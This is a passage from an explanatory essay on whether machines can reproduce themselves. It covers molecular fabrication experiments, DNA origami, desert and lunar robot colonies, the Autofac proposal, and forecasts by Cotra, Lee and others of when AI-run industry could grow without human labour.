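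In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon, without preparing a spot for the carbon. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, mainly by replacing a germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to cut an L-shaped hole about ten atoms in size.

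These results count against Smalley's claim that a robot arm would usually produce the wrong reaction. With a prepared surface and a suitable tool, the right reaction usually occurred, without water or an enzyme. Smalley was right that the details around the reacting atoms matter, since the same tool's success rate rose from 54 to 93 per cent when the surface changed. The list of reactions is still very short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a pair of carbon atoms to silicon or to another carbon pair.

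An assembler is still a long way off. Drexler's arm would contain about 4 million atoms, not counting its motors or its grip, while the largest carbon pattern described here has 18. The best step that Cowie and colleagues report failed in 2 of 73 attempts, nearly 30 billion times Drexler's error rate. Even 163 successes in a row can only rule out a failure rate above about 2 per cent. Checking can make up for some of these errors, because the microscope shows the result of each step. Blue and colleagues used a second tool to remove a silicon atom left by a mistake.

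The work also took place in a near-perfect vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 degrees. Each molecule serves as a tool once, and then the operators move to a fresh one. The method has made almost no progress toward closure, because chemists made the molecules in the ordinary way and the method can't yet make any part of the microscope.

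All three papers are preprints from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell products built atom by atom. Their authors include Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for assemblers for decades. Blue and colleagues say their data are not public because the company owns them. The papers give detailed counts, and the pictures match the simulations, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

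### Copying with DNA

DNA can form small structures in warm water, without a vacuum. In DNA origami, chemists mix a long strand with short strands, called staples, that stick to it at chosen places and fold it into a shape. *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology*, a 2025 review, describes the standard recipe, which folds a virus's strand of about 7,249 letters with more than 200 staples. The finished shape can't make the long strand or the staples.

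Some DNA structures can copy themselves if people supply the parts. In 2017 Xiaojin He and his colleagues made flat rafts of DNA origami that joined in pairs. A pair gathered loose rafts from the solution and lined them up. Ultraviolet light then fixed the new rafts to each other, and warming separated the copy from the original. After 24 cycles there were more than 7 million copies. Like Penrose's wooden blocks, the rafts depended on people, because the researchers had folded all of them beforehand and controlled the light and temperature.

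More recent work has made DNA structures more active. *Dynamic Control of DNA Origami Self-Assembly by Transcriptional Modules* (2026) discusses assemblies that consume chemical fuel as they form and disassemble, as living systems do. A machine that reproduced would need such an energy supply, but it would also have to make new DNA strands. Cells make theirs with enzymes, which they make with ribosomes. A DNA machine that could do all of this would be very close to a living cell.

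### Factories that stay put

Even a working molecular factory wouldn't be a wild robot. In their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that move about, live on natural resources or mutate. A factory could sit on a desk, with no way to escape into the wild, and build another factory from prepared chemicals when somebody told it to.

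This is compatible with Hall's claim that molecular manufacturing needs self-replication, because a machine can copy itself without being free-living. Hall's factories would copy themselves, but he thought that a design like a bacterium, floating alone in a nutrient solution, was probably inefficient. He wanted the machines to stay attached to a shared framework that would supply their materials and instructions. Zyvex also planned to keep the computer and the power supply outside its assembler, because that would be simpler and safer.

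To turn such a factory into a wild robot, a builder would have to put the instructions and power supply on board, add a way to find raw materials, and replace the prepared chemicals with a system that could extract purified chemicals from leaves, air or soil. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be possible but very difficult, and that hardly anyone would have a reason to do it. They still wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

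## How robots might reproduce without molecular nanotechnology

Ordinary industry already reproduces itself. Lathes cut the parts for new lathes, and steelworks are built with beams from older steelworks. Together, the world's mines, mills and factories make every kind of machine they contain, without molecular assemblers. They also grow as the world economy expands by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in about 23 years.

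Industry's ability to reproduce itself is strong evidence that machines can reproduce without molecular nanotechnology, but it isn't quite proof, because industry depends on people to dig, drive, repair and make decisions. Ribosomes, which are molecular machines, build people, so someone could argue that industry still needs molecular machines to reproduce. Industry is a complete counterexample only if ordinary machines can do the work that people do.

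A robot in the wild would also need the whole system to be small. Small workshops have come close to reproducing themselves. A medieval smith with ore, charcoal and clay could make hammers, tongs and chisels, including the ones he used. But the workshop couldn't make the smith, and it couldn't make a robot to replace him because a robot needs motors, sensors and a controller. Engineers can enlarge the workshop or simplify the robot until the workshop can make it.

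### A colony that lives on desert dirt

In 1992 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt were discussing how to turn carbon dioxide from the air into rock. According to Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, they decided the machinery would cost too much to buy, so it would have to build itself. Their 1995 paper proposes a colony of robots called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow", that would turn sunlight, air and dirt into solar panels and more auxons.

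In the layout Freitas and Merkle describe, a ceramic track carrying electricity would cover the desert in a grid of one-metre squares. The auxons, 10 to 30 centimetres in size, would run only on this track, with about one for every ten square metres. Some would scrape up the top inch of soil, and others would carry it to ovens, shape the metal or fit parts together. Kilns eight metres long would make more track. The number of auxons would double every three to six months.

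Desert soil contains plenty of metal, but nearly all of it is in compounds with oxygen. Aluminium makers use a fluoride mineral to help separate the two at a lower temperature. Fluorides are rare, so Lackner and Wendt designed a process that needs only common elements. In simplified form, with iron as the example, it works like this:

1. Silicon takes the oxygen from iron oxide: Si + 2FeO → SiO₂ + 2Fe
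2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the silicon dioxide: SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO
3. Hydrogen takes the oxygen from the carbon monoxide: 2CO + 2H₂ → 2C + 2H₂O
4. Electricity splits the water: 2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

The four steps add up to 2FeO → 2Fe + O₂, because the silicon, carbon and hydrogen cancel out. The colony therefore needs a starting stock of those three elements but doesn't use them up. The full process has ten steps, yields the ten most common elements in the soil, and needs temperatures of up to 2,300 °C.

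Chemists already knew that such reactions work. Bass reports that a Reynolds Metals pilot plant made aluminium with carbon and ran well but cost too much. A colony with free sunlight could tolerate more wasted energy. However, Freitas and Merkle point out that hydrogen leaks very easily at 1,800 °C and could explode in air. They also note that Lackner and Wendt never said which elements the auxons, furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant would contain. Nobody has shown that the robots come close to matter closure, although the chemistry does.

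The growth estimate also looks optimistic. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. That is twenty doublings, which would cover about 5,600 square kilometres, a little less than Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, so the colony would have to double every 3.7 months to do it in ten years.

Energy probably rules out anything that fast. In sunny places, commercial solar panels take roughly six months to a year to generate the energy used to make them. If a colony put all its energy into new panels, its doubling time would be 0.69 times that period, or about four to eight months. But it would also have to build tracks, ovens and robots, and its very high-temperature chemistry would probably use more energy per panel than a modern factory does. A doubling time of a year or more seems more likely.

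Lackner and Wendt wanted the auxons to be simple and expendable. Each would react only to what was near it, with no central computer. "An auxon can jump off a cliff and you won't miss it," Lackner told Bass. People might occasionally reprogram some of the machines, and a radio signal could shut down the solar panels. The physicists estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

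This proposal comes closest to long-range self-reproduction of any for machines on Earth. The colony would operate outdoors and, if it could make its own chips, would need no deliveries after the first stock. But an auxon that left the track would lose power, so no single robot could start a new colony somewhere else. The colony could spread only at its edges. Lackner and Wendt were trying to show that the idea wasn't impossible, and didn't draw blueprints for actual robots. They hoped to start designing prototypes within months, but nobody seems to have built one.

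### Simpler parts for a simpler robot

Bass's account mentions computer chips alongside rods and cogs, although chips are the hardest import on Marinko's list. Ellery's 2016 paper about machines for the Moon, *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, leaves chips out. He notes that a chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 processes, and he considers such a factory totally infeasible for a self-replicating system.

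He starts from the RepRap printer. To copy itself without people, it would have to make its own motors, electronics and other bought parts. It would also need a wrist to assemble them, wheels to go and find ore, and a power supply. He suggests a simpler replacement for each of the difficult parts:

| Usual part | Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Motor with permanent magnets | Motor with wire coils in both the fixed and the moving part | Winding and assembling the coils |
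| Computer chip | Vacuum tubes acting as artificial neurons | Bulk and breakdowns |
| Camera chip | Selenium, which responds to light | Selenium is scarce |
| Solar cell | Mirrors or lenses that heat a vacuum tube until it gives off electrons | Only about 10 per cent efficient |
| Battery | Flywheel | Needs good bearings |
| Copper wire | Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt | Poor conductor |
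| Carbon-based plastic insulation | Silicone | Needs chlorine to make |

Several replacements share the same technology. Vacuum tubes could run the controller, generate electricity and fire the electron beam of a metal printer. Motors could drive the wheels, lathes, pumps and flywheels. The robot would therefore need fewer kinds of parts.

Using Kovar for the wire looks like a mistake. Ellery describes it as a good conductor, but it has nearly 30 times the electrical resistance of copper, so a motor with Kovar coils would waste proportionally more energy as heat at the same current and wire thickness. Plain iron would be better, at about six times the resistance of copper. On Earth a robot could use aluminium, which is common in soil and conducts well, though extracting it takes a lot of energy.

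Vacuum tubes may be more reliable than their reputation suggests. Ellery cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. But a computer needs many tubes. The wartime code-breaking machine Colossus had about 2,400, and if each lasted 50,000 hours on average, one would fail about every 21 hours. Ellery therefore avoids a general-purpose computer. The robot would store its programs in magnetic memory and print a small circuit for each task.

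His team had tested only a few of these parts. Its first motor used wires that shorten when they heat up. The printed plastic version had too much friction. A metal version worked, but heating and cooling limited it to about one turn a second. The team then went back to an ordinary motor, whose core is made of thin steel layers separated by insulation. The team printed the layers but joined them with struts, which would let stray currents flow through the core and waste energy. In another test, a circuit of two artificial neurons steered a small robot round obstacles, but the team hadn't yet printed any circuits.

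*Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reports that Ellery expected a fully functioning printed motor within a few months, though he thought the electronics would probably take much longer. In the 2016 paper, he sees no fundamental obstacle to self-replication but says organising the whole system would be as hard as making the parts.

His machines would get iron from lunar soil, but nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium would have to come from the remains of metal asteroids that hit the Moon. Some of these remains might lie deep underground, and he suggests that people could control the drilling remotely. On Earth, iron, carbon and salt would be easier to get, but an ordinary forest is unlikely to have usable ores of the four scarcer elements. The tubes would also be harder to make on Earth, because the robot would have to pump the air out of them, while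 the Moon already has a vacuum.

*Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* describes a rover that would carry a 3D printer and search for materials to build a copy of itself. This is almost exactly the kind of robot that the argument about predators depends on, but it would also have to carry or build the furnaces and chemical plant. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery now describes something much closer to an industrial estate than to a wandering robot, an "industrial ecology" on the Moon that recycles its chemicals, builds modular factories and runs on nuclear fission.

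Other designs for space machines use chips brought from Earth. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a probe that would weigh less than 100 kilograms, not counting the components it carries for its copies, and have about 18 square metres of solar panels. It would print parts from metal clay, and one robot arm could both gather material and assemble the parts. The probe can be this small because it makes only the easier parts, but it has to stop reproducing when it runs out of electronics.

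*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) suggests landing a primitive set of machines that can't fully copy itself and improving it over time. The paper predicts that, after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. This plan solves the chip problem by building a whole lunar industry, so it offers little support for the idea that a lone robot could copy itself.

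### Robots with a supplier

A robot needs much less equipment to copy itself if somebody else makes its parts. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a forum post, proposes a robot about the size of a RepRap that would assemble copies of itself from parts it ordered online, with no human help. The simplest version would be an arm with hobby motors, a few webcams and grippers for handling screws. It would check that the right parts had arrived, screw them together and test the result.

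The author argues that such an arm could sell cheaply, because existing robot arms cost about twice as much as their components. The arm would save labour such as the more than nine hours a person takes to build a RepRap. But the author hadn't built the arm, and thought learning to write the software might take years.

One reader asked why the robot shouldn't simply order another finished robot. If that counted as reproduction, any machine that could buy a copy of itself online could reproduce. The arm would do more than place an order, but it would still score only about 1 on Chirikjian's measure because it buys its chips.

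Another reader considered how to make a self-replicating robot more efficient. Specialised robots for mining, refining and transport would do better than one robot that did everything, and they would work better still if they were larger and people did some of the jobs. The reader argued that these changes would eventually turn the design into the present economy. The author agreed that conventional factories would usually be cheaper, and that self-replicating robots make more sense where shipping is expensive or impossible, as on Mars. But a robot arm that depends on courier deliveries would be useless on Mars or in a forest.

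*It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, by an engineer named Feynman (not the famous physicist), describes the Autofac, a machine that would make copies of itself. It would be a 50-kilogram metal box, a metre across, full of robot arms and machine tools a fifth of the usual size. People would feed it 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and it would build a second Autofac next to itself.

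Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build the contents of a machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size should work five times as fast. The Autofac never rests, so it works four times as many hours as a person, but it is clumsy, so he doubles the time:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

He imagines putting Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where one would become about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. They would build their own windmills and steel mills, but people would have to send a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other small parts for each copy. A billion packs would weigh a million tonnes. The software would run mostly in a data centre elsewhere, so an Autofac that lost its connection would stop working.

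The steel mill would also be much larger than the Autofac. Small amounts of molten steel cool quickly, so Feynman guesses that the mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. Early ironworkers used smaller furnaces, but they burned a lot of charcoal for the amount of iron they made.

Readers with engineering experience disagreed about how much of this is new. One thought that an Autofac with imported electronics was already possible, and had been for decades if a person controlled it remotely. In this reader's view, though, it couldn't compete with ordinary factories. Another had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. The machines often ran for six hours or more without help but still needed people. An Autofac would have to run for about 840 hours to make one copy, though Feynman would let it ask people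 for advice.

### Industry without workers

The supply chain could also become automatic. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, considers what might happen to physical production once AI can do people's mental work. The essay divides the process into three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** Hadshar and Davidson estimate that better instructions would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and more people would move into manual work. Together, these changes might raise output about tenfold.
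- **Robots replace the workers.** Robots and automatic factories then build more robots and factories, which could double in number about once a year at first.
- **Nanotechnology takes over.** Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so there would be a strong reason to keep shrinking them.

Nanotechnology therefore comes last, after ordinary robots have learned to multiply. Hadshar and Davidson do allow that AI might develop it sooner.

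The essay estimates the doubling time in two ways. The first uses the value added by American manufacturers in 2022, which was a little under half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, putting all of it into new buildings and equipment would double their stock in about two years. The essay suggests that AI could cut this to a year or less by running the factories better. The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot as capable as a good manual worker would take to earn the cost of building it. The simplest calculation gives five months, and adjustments raise this to about a year.

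Both methods assume that money can be converted into any kind of machine, including the few parts that are hardest to make. Factories also buy ore, electricity and transport from businesses whose own equipment would have to double too. The essay calls its estimates tentative and says that another kind of equipment could limit the robots' reproduction.

Growth could also speed up, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Hadshar and Davidson estimate from other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total time would stay under six years, however many doublings followed.

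With the fastest learning rate, the essay calculates a doubling time of less than a second for humanoid robots, so something would have to slow their growth. The essay uses animals as a guide to the fastest realistic growth. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests a minimum doubling time of days or weeks.

A reader in the forum discussion of *The industrial explosion* objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible way to reproduce, so machines might do better than animals. That is true, but rats grow by means of ribosomes, so the six weeks they take to reproduce is better evidence about molecular machines than about lathes and furnaces. The reader also relayed David Manheim's objection that the best workers might be many times better than average, so AI direction could raise output more than the essay estimates. This would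 make the human stage more productive without making robots better at copying themselves.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill later kept the same order, placing "autonomous replicators" before atomically precise manufacturing. They discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might set. If they are right about the order, self-reproducing industry won't require molecular nanotechnology. But their replicators could depend on the whole industrial system around them.

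### Ten years or fifty

Forecasters disagree widely about when machines could run an industry without people. Cotra and Lee debated this in 2026. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that controls enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep increasing its own population without human labour. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

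Cotra and Lee partly disagree about what holds today's humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects that their "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies, so progress in AI could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

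Repair is the more serious difficulty. Cotra argues that if production of good robots doubled every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they can with solar panels. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about ten million, in line with Cotra's view that an AI civilisation needs millions of bodies. About five million will be working then if each robot lasts a year, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasts only a week. Lee's worry about robots whose elbow motors wear out in a week therefore matters more than how many robots manufacturers can make.

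Lee bases his caution on experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots working well on pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them grew, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He also expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, and people have to be on site to do them, for example at a mine in Chile.

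Much industrial knowledge isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, because chipmakers are already struggling to keep up with demand. AI might also become so good at learning that it could work out the missing knowledge by trial and error.

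Cotra's argument is persuasive for chip factories, where automation could be very profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that it is weaker for the many obscure suppliers of those factories. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work, so her forecast depends heavily on how soon such robots arrive.

Cotra treats nanobots as a separate route to self-sufficient AI and thinks their probability is hard to dismiss, so her forecast includes them as well as ordinary robots. Lee raises the possibility that some human abilities, such as healing a cut finger, depend on a kind of technology that steel and plastic can't match. If he is right, replacing the last workers might require something like molecular machinery. But factories can swap worn parts, as they do now, so robots wouldn't need to heal, though it would help.

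Two years earlier, Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, estimated that AI would probably need more than a century to become fully independent of people "at the current level of technology". He listed 21 abilities it would need, such as self-repair, mining and self-replication, and asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each. A rating of 5 meant the ability might take over a century to achieve. Four of the five trials gave broadly similar ratings, in which self-replication was among the hardest abilities and every ability was easier with human help.

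In the fifth trial, Gemini's answer was the reverse: AI would find most of the abilities easier to achieve alone in space. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, including plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations. But the same chatbot gave opposite answers to the same question, which mainly shows how unreliable the method is. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much. Cotra and Lee at least give reasons that people can check, so their forecasts deserve more weight than his estimate of a century.

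### An industry and a lone robot

Even if Cotra is right, a robot could not copy itself alone, just as a worker bee can't without its hive. Reproduction would take the whole industrial system, including mines in Chile, chip factories in Taiwan, and the ships and power lines between them.

Such an industry wouldn't need to escape predators either. Factories have had almost none for more than two centuries, and people built more when they had the money, materials and labour. An automatic industry might grow faster, but mainly because it wouldn't be limited by the supply of human labour.

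An industry could become a wild replicator if engineers made it small enough to work in one place. Nobody knows how small it would have to be, but the designs give a rough idea. A modern solar panel weighs about 11 kilograms per square metre. If Lackner and Wendt's colony weighed 20 kilograms per square metre, including its tracks, ovens and robots, a football field of it would weigh a little over 100 tonnes. NASA's proposed lunar seed factory would also have weighed 100 tonnes. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both figures are partly guesses and neither design includes a convincing way to make chips.

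A self-replicating robot built from ordinary machinery and living in the wild would therefore probably look like a small, hot factory that stays in place and slowly builds a copy of itself nearby. Anything much smaller or more mobile would need either a simpler controller than anyone has yet designed or the molecular machinery that these proposals try to avoid. A fully automated industry of ordinary robots might eventually develop that machinery, which would then allow its robots to replicate in the wild.
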